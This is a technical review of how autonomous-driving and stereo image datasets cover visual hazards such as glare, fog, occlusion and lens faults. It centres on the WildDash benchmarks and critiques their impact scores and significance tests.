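ACDC has segmentation labels but no ready-made boxes around traffic lights and signs, so *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* derived these boxes from the segmentation. An auditor should therefore count only images with ground truth for the task at hand, rather than all images with a weather label.

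### Absent from the images or present but unlabelled

A dash or a cross in a table of conditions can mean either that the images don't show the condition or that nobody recorded whether they do, and auditors can't determine which from the labels.

Wet roads are the clearest example. In their table, Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues list 27 datasets as containing rain but not wet roads or reflections from them. Rain wets roads, so most of these datasets must contain wet roads, but an audit based on the table would report 27 gaps.

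Similarly, KITTI contains lighting hazards even though it is labelled as 100% daytime and 100% clear or cloudy. In 2017 the analysts accepted one of its images as highly underexposed, with large parts that contain little more than sensor noise. They also found glare, motion blur and deep shadows.

Hazards in BDD100K can get lost because they are unlabelled. Assion and colleagues wanted clean daytime images from the dataset to which they could add artificial weather. Only the object detection images have weather and time tags, so the team could filter only the segmentation images that also belong to the detection set. They then checked the filtered images by eye and removed those with wrong tags, poor focus or windscreen reflections. This was sensible for their purpose, but the rejected images would have been valuable to an auditor because they show real camera faults that no tag records.

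Sometimes the place and time of recording rule out a hazard without a search of the images. Leddar PixSet was recorded in Quebec in the summer months, so nobody needs to look through its 29,000 frames for snow. In nuScenes, location rules out snow only for the Singapore recordings, since it does snow in Boston, the other city. Cityscapes supplies the outside temperature with its images, which could narrow a search for frost or fog.

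In all other cases, the audit should distinguish between "searched for and not found", which is a reason to record new images, and "not labelled", which is a reason to check the existing ones.

### Light and glare

Stereo datasets cover light-source hazards better than any other part of the checklist. Two of these hazards each have accepted images in four of the five groups: a lit object that is overexposed in an otherwise well-exposed scene, and a prominent object that is only half lit.

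Driving datasets have plenty of night scenes but few with documented glare. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) credits three datasets with glare, and one of them, Adver-City, is simulated. "Night" is also a broad label, since a lamp-lit city street and an unlit country road pose different problems for a camera. The survey notes that annotating real low-light scenes is expensive, so some researchers darken daytime images or use a simulator instead.

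*Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) describes a small real-world dataset that separates these cases. The team drove four kinds of route (campus, motorway, residential and rural) in each of six conditions (direct sunlight, low light, no light, fog, rain and snow). One extra campus recording in sufficient light brings the total to 25 scenarios, each filmed by five cameras around the car. An auditor can easily check whether the dataset includes direct sunlight on a rural road, which is rarely possible with larger datasets. But the dataset treats the six conditions as separate, so it does not document combinations such as rain in the dark.

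The video dataset by Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues also has glare labels, on a much larger scale. Teams that need graded glare still have to rely on simulation. *When Color-Space Decoupling Meets Diffusion for Adverse-Weather Image Restoration* (2025) introduces DriveWeather, which adds glare to driving images at five levels and places it using the sun's position and the scene's depth.

### Occlusion

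Occlusion was among the hazards found most often in 2015, but the 2017 results are weaker than this suggests. The stereo list has entries for near objects that hide much of what is behind them, an irregularly perforated object close to the camera, and an object of which only small parts remain visible. Each entry has an accepted image, two from Middlebury's indoor scenes and one from Sintel, but none shows a real road. HCI had candidates for all three entries, but the analysts set them all aside as doubtful.

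Partly hidden cars and pedestrians are so common in city traffic that a large driving dataset probably contains them, but they are difficult to find and count. The nuScenes annotations record how visible each object is, so an auditor can list the mostly hidden pedestrians without viewing every image.

*Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds four types of artificial occlusion to the camera images to imitate something blocking the sensor's view. This lets a team repeat a test with exactly the same blockage. A child hidden behind a parked van is a separate hazard on a checklist, and this dataset can't fill that gap.

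### Reflection

Reflections are one of the largest gaps in the stereo datasets. The 2017 list has 11 entries on reflections that involve several objects, such as a car and its mirror image in the same image row. Only one, a large and irregular mirror-like reflection, has an accepted match. Four have doubtful matches and six have none. Poor ground truth from laser scanners cannot fully explain the gap, since Sintel and Freiburg are computer-generated and have exact distances for every surface. Their designers may have put few mirrors in the scenes.

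Water is the most common mirror-like surface on roads. *FRED* (2026) presents a dataset of flooded roads, recorded with several kinds of sensor. The paper notes that automated cars have failed to cope with flood water in several reported incidents, while datasets for adverse conditions have concentrated on night, rain, snow and fog. DriveWeather includes simulated puddles. Neither dataset is a substitute for scenes with glass fronts, polished vehicles or the mirrored objects on the stereo list, where the false image is upright and looks like something a car could hit.

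### Weather

In 2017, only three of the ten entries on air and other media had an accepted stereo image, and two of those three were computer-generated. Real images of bad weather are now much easier to find, at least for tasks that need only one camera. *FogDrive* (2026) lists several sources. Seeing Through Fog covers about 10,000 km of driving and has about 100,000 annotations, and the Canadian dataset CADC has 7,000 frames of snow. The small surround-view dataset from 2026 includes real fog, rain and snow on each of its four routes.

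The remaining weakness is limited coverage of hazard severity. ACDC's roughly 1,000 foggy images have no measured fog density, so a team can calculate an average score for fog but not the density at which its system starts to fail. FogDrive was built to fill this gap with simulated fog at calibrated levels. Among earlier simulated datasets, Adver-City has one fog level and SCOPE has three.

Artificial weather can leave out some of the effects that make real weather difficult. Assion and colleagues note that an earlier method for adding rain drew each streak individually but had no grey sky, wet road, puddles or drops on the lens. An image made this way might match a checklist entry on falling rain but not one on a wet windscreen. Their own dataset, A-BDD, includes these effects. Its 63,700 images are all versions of the same 1,820 daytime scenes, so it is useful for comparing levels of rain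 on one street but adds no new streets and no rain at night.

An audit should list simulated and real examples separately. A team can then use the simulated ones to study severity and still see that it needs, say, 30 real images of dense fog.

### Camera and lens faults

Camera faults are the least covered family of hazards. Only nine of the 34 entries on the camera had an accepted image in 2017, and none of those nine concerned the camera's electronics. The survey of 36 driving datasets has no column for dirty lenses, poor focus or any other camera fault, so a team that relied on it would not notice the gap.

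*Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) reports that a shortage of data often hinders research on blocked or dirty cameras. It names Valeo's WoodScape as the first published dataset of soiled lenses. The dataset by Ouattara and colleagues now provides many real images from cameras behind a windscreen with water or snow on the glass.

*DRIVE-C* (2026) adds artificial degradations at several severity levels to real driving footage, because KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo offer no systematic control over the type or strength of a fault. Such a dataset can show how quickly performance drops as severity increases, provided that the artificial faults resemble real ones.

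None of these descriptions mentions a cracked lens, reflections between lens elements or a stereo pair with one camera out of focus, all of which were on the list in 2017. A team with its own test vehicle can fill some of these gaps more easily than it can record fog. It can park in front of a static scene, record it with clean lenses, then put mud on one lens and record it again. The ground truth from the first recording is still correct for the second.

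## WildDash: a benchmark built from the hazard list

A team can put mud on a lens and photograph a car park, but it can't stage a snowstorm on a motorway or low sun over a crowded market, so it has to find other people's recordings of such scenes. Zendel and colleagues did this for WildDash, their benchmark of road images. They started from ten hazard clusters, which they had merged from catalogue entries, and searched for images to match, whereas in their two audits they had searched other groups' datasets for hazards.

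### From the list to the images

The gaps found in the stereo audits were of limited use for planning WildDash, because many of the missing tests need two cameras and WildDash tests segmentation of single images. Zendel and colleagues therefore worked from a newly filtered hazard list. They reviewed existing segmentation datasets in general terms and found that most concentrate on one region, usually in a Western country. They did not first audit these datasets entry by entry, so their plan covered every cluster on the new list, whether or not another dataset already had images of it.

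The images come from dashcam videos on YouTube. Some of the people who uploaded them had chosen an open licence, and others gave permission individually. A video became a candidate if it met four conditions:

- a dashcam recorded it
- the camera faced the direction of travel
- at least one hazard occurs in it
- it includes some frames from before and after the hazard.

The last condition makes no difference to a test on single images, but it leaves room to extend the benchmark to video.

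Zendel and colleagues picked about 1,800 of the candidate frames with particular hazards in mind. They graded each frame for the ten clusters and labelled its environment (city, highway, off-road, overland, suburban, tunnel or other) and road shape (straight, curve, roundabout, intersection or other). They used these labels to choose a varied final set of 70 validation images, which they published with ground truth, and 156 benchmark images, whose ground truth they keep hidden. Fifteen of the 156 are negative test cases, which leaves 141 images within the system's specification.

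An annotation service drew the ground truth, and Zendel and colleagues spent many more hours making it consistent. *Robust Semantic Segmentation with Ladder-DenseNet Models* (2018) still reports inconsistent labels for terrain and vegetation and for cars and trucks, so it evaluates WildDash results only on broader categories. Such faults matter in a hazard test because a wrong label lowers the score just as a hazard does. The changelog on the WildDash website lists improved ground truth for the validation images in September 2018.

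Cars and trucks are hard to separate in other datasets too. A pickup is a truck under the rules of Mapillary Vistas, but when Zendel and colleagues relabelled that dataset for WildDash 2, they found 2,654 pickups labelled as cars and only 33 as trucks. They gave pickups and vans their own classes to reduce the confusion.

### Why country, camera and season vary too

If all the snow images in a test set came from Norway and all the clear ones from Brazil, a system might do worse on the snow images because of the snow or because of Norwegian road signs. Similarly, if one cheap camera had recorded all the night scenes, nobody could separate the effect of darkness from that of the camera. Mixing countries, cameras, roads and seasons within each hazard makes it less likely that their effects will be mistaken for the hazard's.

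There is also evidence that a change of surroundings alone lowers performance. Zendel and colleagues trained the same network separately on Cityscapes and on a similar number of images from Mapillary Vistas. On the WildDash benchmark, the Cityscapes version reached an mIoU of 15.4% and the Mapillary version 27.4%. Mapillary's images come from all over the world but mostly show clear weather by day, so much of the difference probably comes from the variety of places and cameras rather than from training on bad weather.

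The mixing is limited because seven environments and five road shapes make 35 combinations, so 141 images average about four per combination, and fewer once they are divided by hazard. Some hazards also remain tied to places. Images of snow, for example, will always come mostly from cold countries. An auditor who finds a large effect for one hazard should check where those images come from before attributing the effect to the hazard.

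### WildDash 2

In 2018, the makers of WildDash said they wanted more images for each cluster, especially at high severity. A beta version of WildDash 2 followed in June 2020, and the paper describing it was published in 2022. WildDash 2 has 5,032 images, more than 20 times as many as the first version, taken from public dashcam videos recorded in over 150 countries.

Zendel and colleagues searched specifically for difficult scenes and for regions that other datasets neglect. More than 2,000 of the images come from such regions, including Africa, the Middle East and Oceania. Their map shows an uneven spread, from one to nine scenes in some places to more than 200 in others.

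No two images in WildDash overlap in what they show, which helps anyone who wants to treat each image as a separate test. For comparison, the roughly 10,000 images with ground truth in the Indian Driving Dataset come from only 150 driving sequences.

Of the 5,032 images, 4,256 are public, and anyone with access may train on them. The other 776 form the benchmark. Of these, 144 are negative test cases, and the remaining 632 test the system within its specification. Under the rules on the WildDash website, training on the benchmark images counts as cheating. A team must also use the same settings for every image and may submit only three times, which stops it from adjusting its system until the score improves.

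A company may not be able to use the images to audit its own product. The licence excludes commercial use, and only registered scientific users get access, because faces and number plates are visible. Zendel and colleagues left the faces unblurred so that networks would not learn to recognise people by a blurred patch.

### Reading the hazard shares as an auditor

Zendel and colleagues published the share of WildDash 2 images at each severity level. The last two columns below are calculated from these shares. The final column assumes that the 632 benchmark images have the same mix of severity levels as the whole dataset, which is only roughly true.

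| Hazard cluster | Low | High | Images at "high" in the whole dataset | Expected at "high" in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 43.4% | 6.0% | 302 | 38 |
| Road coverage | 16.0% | 10.6% | 533 | 67 |
| Distortion | 9.4% | 0.1% | 5 | 1 |
| Hood | 16.3% | 18.9% | 951 | 119 |
| Occlusion | 34.0% | 41.0% | 2,063 | 259 |
| Overexposure | 6.8% | 8.2% | 413 | 52 |
| Particles | 4.4% | 1.9% | 96 | 12 |
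| Underexposure | 5.7% | 6.7% | 337 | 42 |
| Variations | 5.2% | 0.5% | 25 | 3 |
| Windscreen | 33.3% | 4.1% | 206 | 26 |

All ten clusters occur at both levels, so a simple count gives 20 of 20 cells. If the auditor requires at least 30 images per cell, the whole dataset fills 18, because high distortion and high variations fall short. The benchmark, which is a fairer test because its ground truth is hidden, would fill about 15. It would also fall short on high particles, high windscreen and low particles, the last with an expected 28 images.

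Twelve images with high particles are very few for a cluster that combines fog, rain and snow. Even if a system passed on all 12, its failure rate in such conditions could be as high as 22%, by the same 95% bound as before. The bound for dense fog alone is probably higher, since the 12 might include only three or four images of it.

The severe hazards in WildDash 2 are also mostly ordinary. Occlusion and hood account for about 60% of all "high" grades, and both are routine for a dashcam, which sits behind the windscreen above the car's own hood and often films dense traffic. Rare weather and odd vehicles contribute much less, although Zendel and colleagues were looking for them.

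The shares add up to far more than 100% because an average image has about one hazard at "high" and 1.7 at "low". This overlap is realistic, but it makes the effects of individual hazards hard to separate.

Each of the three thinnest clusters has a different explanation. The distortion cluster is thin because the public videos contained no frames with strong lens distortion. The first WildDash included a few images that Zendel and colleagues had distorted artificially, to see whether they would confuse a network. They stopped doing this in WildDash 2 to keep the dataset real. This seems a defensible choice for a benchmark with a single overall score, but a separate, clearly marked set of distorted images would have taken little extra work, because software can warp the ground truth in exactly the same way as the image. A team that needs real distortion could use KITTI-360, which has annotated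 images from fisheye cameras.

Variations are scarce because unusual vehicles and clothing are rare on the road. For this hazard, the variety of things shown matters more than the number of images.

Particles are scarce partly because rain in a still image often shows only on the windscreen, if at all. The drops in the air probably disappear because they move too fast for the camera's exposure. A raindrop 2 mm across falls at about 6.5 metres per second, so it passes any one point in about 0.3 milliseconds. That is only 3% of a 10-millisecond exposure, which leaves a faint streak at best. People still notice the movement in a video, so an analyst who searches videos for rain can easily end up with still frames that hardly show it.

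### What selection by hazard costs

*Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation* (2022) contrasts WildDash, which targets edge cases likely to break an algorithm, with Mapillary Vistas, which aims for a typical distribution of driving scenes. The shares in the table therefore do not show how often hazards occur on the road, and the overall WildDash score does not estimate the failure rate there.

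The overall score also depends on which hazards were easy to find. WildDash scores each image separately and then averages the scores, so a large area of easy road in one image doesn't outweigh a difficult image. But severe occlusion appears in about 20 times as many images as severe particles, so it has about 20 times as much influence on the average. A system that improved greatly in fog would hardly move up the ranking.

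The public videos also lack reliable depth data, because recording it would take a dedicated measuring vehicle, and driving one through 150 countries would be impractical. WildDash 2 therefore can't fill the gaps in the stereo datasets or test systems that combine camera images with measured distances. Some of the blur may also come from video compression, since the blur cluster includes compression artifacts. A car's own camera would not produce these artifacts, because it sends uncompressed images straight to the computer.

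The searches probably also found spectacular hazards more easily than dull ones, because people choose what to upload. A driver may well post a video of a blizzard, but few would post one because the picture is slightly out of focus.

A more basic problem is that largely the same people wrote the hazard list, chose the images and graded them. Zendel describes the catalogue, the stereo audit and both versions of WildDash as one continuous effort, and was the main author on all four papers. A dataset collected from ten clusters unsurprisingly contains all ten. If the catalogue lacks a hazard, nobody searched for it, and the published table has no row that would show its absence.

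The grades raise a similar concern. Someone who chose a frame for its glare may be inclined to grade the glare as "high". Neither WildDash paper reports how often two people agreed on a grade. Another group could check the grades with little effort by regrading a few hundred public images without seeing the original grades. The drop in performance on images graded "high" is also a partial check, because the tested systems are not given the grades.

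### Who uses WildDash now

In April 2026, WildDash's panoptic leaderboard listed only three entries, with combined PQ scores of 27.8%, 27.4% and 24.2%. The page does not date the entries. According to WildDash's *Algorithm Details*, Zendel trained the second-placed entry as a baseline, and WildDash describes the first-placed one in the same way. The third comes from outside the group, and its makers report in *Robust Vision Challenge 2020* (2020) that it was the winning panoptic entry in a competition. The list may understate past use, because the site moves older results to an archive.

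More groups have entered the leaderboard for semantic segmentation, partly because WildDash was included in the Robust Vision Challenge in 2018, 2020 and 2022. One model must handle several datasets in this challenge, so teams had to submit results to WildDash whether or not they were interested in visual hazards. *An Empirical Study on Multi-Domain Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2022) describes the 2022 edition, which used six datasets.

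*Automated Label Unification for Multi-Dataset Semantic Segmentation with GNNs* (2024) compares 11 results on the semantic benchmark, from methods published between 2019 and 2024. The best reached 50.0% on the combined score, in which negative test cases count for 18.6%. The six models trained on public WildDash 2 images scored between 45.4% and 50.0%, while the five trained without them scored between 32.2% and 40.5%.

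Practice with hazards does not explain all of this difference. A model that has not trained on WildDash's labels may not put vans and billboards in their own classes, and it loses points for this in any weather. Models not trained on WildDash are still more informative for an auditor. The public and hidden images come from the same kind of search, so the conditions in the hidden images are no longer unfamiliar to a model trained on the public ones.

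Backhaus, Luettel and Maehlisch (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation for Semantic Segmentation*, kept WildDash out of their training data and used it to test robustness. They compared two ways of adding images to a model that had first learned from Cityscapes. One version received more Cityscapes images, with labels that the first model had generated. The other received images from many different datasets, with labels partly based on human annotation:

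| Extra training images | mIoU on Cityscapes | mIoU on WildDash |
|---|---|---|
| More of Cityscapes | 77.8% | 50.2% |
| Many other datasets | 78.3% | 66.5% |

The two models look equally good on Cityscapes but are 16 points apart on WildDash, so a team that tested only on Cityscapes would have had no reason to prefer either. The comparison is not fully controlled, since the better model had about twice as many extra images. Backhaus and colleagues also measured performance on WildDash during training, so the test images may have influenced which version of the model they kept.

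Neither paper breaks its WildDash results down by hazard. Each reports one score for the whole dataset, which can show that a model is more robust but not whether it has improved in fog, in glare or only on foreign roads. Backhaus and colleagues write that off-road driving has no equivalent of WildDash, so they tested their off-road models only on held-out images from GOOSE, the dataset that also supplied their main training images.

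## Measuring what each hazard does to performance

Hazard coverage is worth measuring only if the listed hazards, such as glare, make images harder for a vision system. Zendel and colleagues tested this on stereo images by comparing errors inside and outside the areas experts marked, and on WildDash by comparing performance on images with and without each hazard.

### Errors inside the marked areas

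During the 2015 audit, the experts drew 236 outlines around hazards in the Middlebury and KITTI images. Zendel and colleagues then ran six stereo algorithms on these datasets. They counted a pixel as wrong if its disparity was off by more than two pixels or if the algorithm gave no answer, and they ignored pixels without ground truth. They compared the share of wrong pixels in four kinds of region:

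- the outline the expert had drawn
- a box around the outline
- boxes of the same size at random positions in the same image
- the whole image, apart from a strip at the left edge.

The random boxes are a control. If small size alone raised error rates, or if the images with hazards were harder throughout, the random boxes would have high error rates too.

The table gives the error rate inside the outlines divided by the error rate for whole images. The algorithms differ in how they search for matching pixels. SAD, the simplest, compares the brightness of small blocks, while SCAA combines evidence from several image scales.

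| Algorithm | Middlebury 2006 | Middlebury 2014 | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.17 |
| Census block matching | 1.83 | 1.58 | 1.68 |
| SGBM | 1.95 | 1.67 | 1.84 |
| Cost-volume filtering | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.29 |
| PatchMatch | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| SCAA | 1.15 | 1.97 | 1.05 |

All 18 ratios are above 1. A ratio of 1.5 means an algorithm with 20% wrong pixels overall has 30% wrong pixels inside the outlines. KITTI has both the lowest and the highest ratio, and Zendel and colleagues attribute its erratic results to the missing ground truth.

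### Testing whether the difference is due to chance

A later journal version of the paper, which Zendel reprints in his dissertation, repeats the experiment with 100 random boxes for each marked area. The ratios changed slightly, to between 1.07 and 2.31. This version also adds a Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

For each image pair, the tester subtracts one region's error rate from another's. They rank these differences by size, ignoring their signs, then add up the ranks, counting a rank as negative if its difference was negative. If neither region is harder, the sum should be close to zero. Dividing the sum by its standard deviation, √(N(N + 1)(2N + 1)/6) for N image pairs, gives a value z. If there is no real difference, z falls outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time.

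Suppose the marked area has more errors in eight of ten image pairs, and the two exceptions have the smallest differences. Ranks 3 to 10 add up to 52, and subtracting ranks 1 and 2 leaves 49. The standard deviation of this sum is 19.6, so z is 2.5, and the tester can conclude that the marked areas are harder.

In the results below, a positive z means that the outlines had more errors:

| Algorithm | Outline against whole image | Outline against random boxes | Outline against its own box |
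|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 4.79 | 4.40 | 4.54 |
| Census block matching | 5.95 | 4.98 | 3.22 |
| SGBM | 4.89 | 4.16 | 2.74 |
| Cost-volume filtering | 2.19 | 2.36 | 0.36 |
| PatchMatch | 4.03 | 3.21 | 0.20 |
| SCAA | 0.87 | 1.28 | 0.58 |
| All six pooled | 9.64 | 8.53 | 4.89 |

For five of the six algorithms, the outlines were significantly harder than both the whole images and the random boxes. The random boxes did not differ significantly from the whole images for any algorithm, so neither the small size of the regions nor the choice of images explains the result.

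SCAA is the exception, as its differences are in the same direction but never reach 1.96. This is probably because 62 of the 98 image pairs with marked hazards come from KITTI, where SCAA did almost as well inside the outlines as elsewhere. But on Middlebury 2014, it has the highest ratio of all.

The pooled values look more certain than they are because they count each image pair six times, once per algorithm. Algorithms tend to struggle with the same images, so the six results are not independent. The separate results for the five algorithms support the conclusion better.

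Zendel and colleagues may also have enlarged the effect by counting missing estimates as wrong. SAD, census block matching and SGBM were set up to discard their estimates where an image has too little texture, one of the hazards the experts marked most often. These three algorithms also have the highest z values in the first column, and they are the only ones that did significantly worse in the outline than in its box. Some of their counted errors may therefore be pixels where it was reasonable to give no estimate. The result does not depend on this alone, since cost-volume filtering and PatchMatch did not use the texture filter and still did worse in the marked areas. A team repeating the experiment should count wrong and missing estimates separately.

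The experiment shows that the marked areas are hard, but not that the experts needed the catalogue to find them. Other experts asked to outline difficult areas without the catalogue might have picked many of the same glare spots and blank walls. The experiment also can't rank the hazards, because most had only one example per dataset.

Zendel and colleagues conclude that annotators can often draw a box instead of an exact outline, which takes much longer.

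### Hazard images among the hardest

In 2017, Zendel and colleagues measured performance on whole images. They ran a newer selection of stereo algorithms on the five dataset groups and sorted the images into five bins by the share of pixels whose disparity was off by more than four pixels: 0–5%, 5–10%, 10–20%, 20–50% and 50–100%. For every algorithm and dataset group, images with a hazard from the checklist were generally over-represented in the two hardest bins and under-represented in the two easiest.

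The analysts' selection rule explains part of this, because it often favoured the strongest example of a hazard. A random sample of images with the same hazards would probably be easier. The paper presents the pattern in charts but doesn't test it statistically.

A hard test set could be useless for comparing algorithms if all of them failed on every image. To check whether hazard images have this problem, Zendel and colleagues compared the 13 hazard images among Sintel's 1,064 with 13 random images and the 13 easiest ones. The hazard images separated the algorithms about as well as the random ones did. When an algorithm fails on a hazard image, the tester also knows that the hazard is a possible reason.

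Zendel and colleagues go further and call the challenging cases a representative subset of the whole dataset. That claim is too strong for a test with 13 images from one animated film. The algorithms may rank in much the same order on the hazard images as on the full dataset, but the hazard images can't be used to estimate the full dataset's error rate because they are harder than average.

### The WildDash impact score

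The stereo experiments treat all hazards together. With WildDash, Zendel and colleagues assessed each of the ten hazard clusters separately. For each cluster, they divided the images by severity (none, low or high) and calculated the mIoU of each group.

The natural measure is the relative loss, which is 1 minus the score with the hazard divided by the score without it. The images graded "low" are a problem, because a slight hazard may or may not be enough to affect the system. Zendel and colleagues treat them as borderline and let them count on either side. The score with the hazard is the lower of the "low" and "high" results, and the score without it is the higher of the "none" and "low" results:

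impact = 1 − min(low, high) / max(none, low).

One model had an mIoU of 32.2 on unaffected images, 23.5 on images with low overexposure and 17.0 on images with high overexposure. The impact is calculated from the lower of the two overexposure scores and the higher of the unaffected and low-overexposure scores. This gives 1 − 17.0/32.2 = 0.47, so overexposure reduced the model's score by nearly half.

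The formula printed in the 2018 paper is different. It has "none" and "high" the wrong way round:

1 − min(low, none) / max(low, high).

With the same three scores, this gives 1 − 23.5/23.5 = 0, which would mean that overexposure did no harm. The formula on the WildDash website has the terms in the right places and gives the impact as a negative percentage, here −47%. It reproduces nine of the ten impacts in the paper exactly and the tenth, for the windscreen, to within rounding. The misprint therefore seems to affect only the formula.

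The table below shows the full results for this model, which Zendel and colleagues trained on all the public Mapillary Vistas images. The last column compares "none" with "high" and ignores the images in between.

| Hazard cluster | None | Low | High | Impact | Loss from none to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 29.0 | 32.2 | 26.6 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Road coverage | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 0.08 | −0.06 |
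| Distortion | 31.4 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Hood | 32.9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Occlusion | 26.4 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Particles | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Windscreen | 31.8 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Variations | 29.0 | 30.7 | 27.9 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

(Anyone who copies this table from a PDF of the paper should check the columns, because text extraction can swap the figures for blur and road coverage. The reprint in Zendel's dissertation gives them in the order used here.)

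Overexposure, underexposure and a visible hood have the largest effects, and the score falls steadily as each becomes more severe. Zendel and colleagues also count blur among the high-impact hazards and describe the loss from distortion as graceful, but the impacts of blur (0.17) and distortion (0.15) are nearly the same.

Oddly, the model did best of all on images with severe road coverage and worst on images with no occlusion, yet both hazards have a positive impact score. For occlusion, WildDash scores only people and vehicles, excluding the largest, which is normally the one in front. Images without occlusion may contain few such objects, or only small and distant ones, which would make their score a poor baseline.

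### Why harmless hazards get a positive score

The impact score can never be negative, because the lower of "low" and "high" is at most "low", and the higher of "none" and "low" is at least "low", so the fraction is never above 1. The score is zero only if performance stays the same or improves at each step from none to low to high. A drop at either step gives a positive impact, even if the drop is due to chance.

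The size of this bias depends on how much the three mIoU values vary by chance. Suppose a hazard has no effect, and each value varies independently around the same true mean with a standard deviation of s. On average, the higher of two such values is 0.56s above the mean and the lower of two is 0.56s below it, so the formula gives an average gap of about 1.13s. If the true mIoU is 30 and s is 2 points, the average impact calculated for a hazard with no effect is about 2.3/30, or 0.08.

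Four of the ten impacts in the table are below 0.10, so they could easily be noise. The true value of s could well be larger than 2 points, because some groups contain few images.

A team can check whether chance explains a measured impact by randomly shuffling the severity grades among its images, recalculating the impact, and repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real impact is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The team should also publish the three scores and the number of images behind each, because a reader can't recover them from the impact.

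Another limitation is that the impact is relative. A system that falls from 40 to 30 has an impact of 0.25, and one that falls from 20 to 18 has an impact of only 0.10, but the first system still performs much better in the hazard. On the WildDash leaderboard, the third-placed entry has a smaller blur impact than the leader (−9% against −21%) but also a lower PQ on images within the specification (28.2% against 32.4%).

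### From one dataset to another

A team can also measure difficulty by testing the same model on several datasets. Zendel and colleagues trained three versions of one network and compared their mIoU:

| Training images | On Cityscapes | On Mapillary Vistas | On the WildDash benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 63.8 | 30.3 | 15.4 |
| Mapillary Vistas, a similar number | 44.8 | 50.2 | 27.4 |
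| Mapillary Vistas, all public images | 46.3 | 52.3 | 29.8 |

The model trained on Cityscapes lost 48 points on WildDash, about three-quarters of its score. Visual hazards seem to explain only part of this loss, although Zendel and colleagues write that the model cannot cope with them effectively. In the table, the model also lost 33 points on Mapillary Vistas, which has mostly clear daytime images, so unfamiliar places, cameras and label rules probably account for much of the loss on WildDash.

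The starting score of 63.8 is also inflated. The Cityscapes validation images come from only three image sequences in Central European cities, so they closely resemble the training images.

The two Mapillary models are a better guide to how hard WildDash is, because they were trained on streets from around the world. Their scores still fell by more than 40% on WildDash. Training on about six times as many Mapillary images raised the WildDash score by only 2.4 points. None of these comparisons can show which hazard caused the loss.

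### Impacts and p-values on WildDash 2

For the larger WildDash 2, Zendel and colleagues used panoptic quality (PQ) instead of mIoU and added a significance test. They compared two models with the same 2019 network design. They trained the first on Mapillary Vistas alone, then made the second by training a copy of the first further on 3,618 WildDash 2 images and the same number of Mapillary images. On the WildDash 2 benchmark, overall PQ was 37.6% for the first model and 42.2% for the second.

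The test is the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares every image in one group with every image in another and counts how often the first group's image scores higher. If the hazard makes no difference, this should happen about half the time. The groups can differ in size, and the scores need not follow a bell curve. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups came from the same distribution.

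| Hazard cluster | Mapillary only: impact | p | With WildDash 2: impact | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | −22.6% | 0.0028 | −15.5% | 0.0588 |
| Road coverage | −46.6% | 0.0002 | −21.0% | 0.0008 |
| Distortion | 0.0% | 0.0967 | 0.0% | 0.0914 |
| Hood | −8.8% | 0.0694 | −6.3% | 0.0191 |
| Occlusion | −3.3% | 0.0202 | −2.6% | 0.1165 |
| Overexposure | −15.7% | 0.0060 | −6.7% | 0.0595 |
| Particles | −30.0% | 0.0007 | −14.8% | 0.0595 |
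| Windscreen | −28.7% | 0.0015 | −26.3% | 0.0028 |
| Underexposure | −28.4% | 0.0003 | −11.0% | 0.0057 |
| Variations | −12.3% | 0.1502 | −6.1% | 0.1115 |

At the common significance threshold of 0.05, which Zendel and colleagues use, seven of the ten hazards had a significant impact on the first model and four on the second. They write that every hazard except distortion and variations had a clearly significant impact on the first model, but the hood's p-value of 0.069 is above the threshold. Elsewhere in the paper, they leave the hood out of the list of significant hazards and note only that some individual classes, such as the recording vehicle itself, show a significant effect.

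Even these counts are too generous, because running ten tests makes a false positive more likely. If all ten hazards were harmless and the tests were independent, there would be a 40% probability (1 − 0.95^10) that at least one p-value would fall below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.005. Five hazards then remain significant for the first model: blur, road coverage, particles, windscreen and underexposure. Only road coverage and windscreen remain significant for the second.

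Bonferroni is stricter than necessary. Holm's method gives the same protection but gradually relaxes the threshold. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on until one fails. With Holm's method, overexposure for the first model and underexposure for the second also become significant. Under both methods, most of the larger effects on the first model remain significant, while the evidence on hood and occlusion is weak.

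A high p-value does not show that a hazard is harmless, because the test may have had too few images to detect an effect. Probably only about 12 of the benchmark's images within the specification have severe particles. If the PQ of individual images has a standard deviation of 15 points, a test at the 0.05 threshold comparing those 12 images with about 590 unaffected ones would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 12 points, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. About three images have severe variations and one has severe distortion, so the test has little chance of detecting an effect for either hazard.

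Zendel and colleagues interpret the second model's higher p-values as a sign that it generalises better. The fall in the impacts is better evidence, since nine of the ten became smaller and the tenth was already zero. The impact of road coverage fell by more than half, but that of the windscreen hardly changed. Extra training can teach a network what a snow-covered road looks like, but it can't recover a pedestrian hidden by a smear on the glass. Because both models processed the same images, a team could test whether the second is more robust by comparing them image by image with the Wilcoxon test.

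The ranking of the hazards also changed between the two WildDash papers. In the 2018 paper, overexposure had the largest impact and particles the smallest. On WildDash 2, the model trained on Mapillary Vistas alone lost the most performance to road coverage and particles, and overexposure came sixth. The rank correlation between the two lists is about −0.2, so they are no more similar than two random orders would be.

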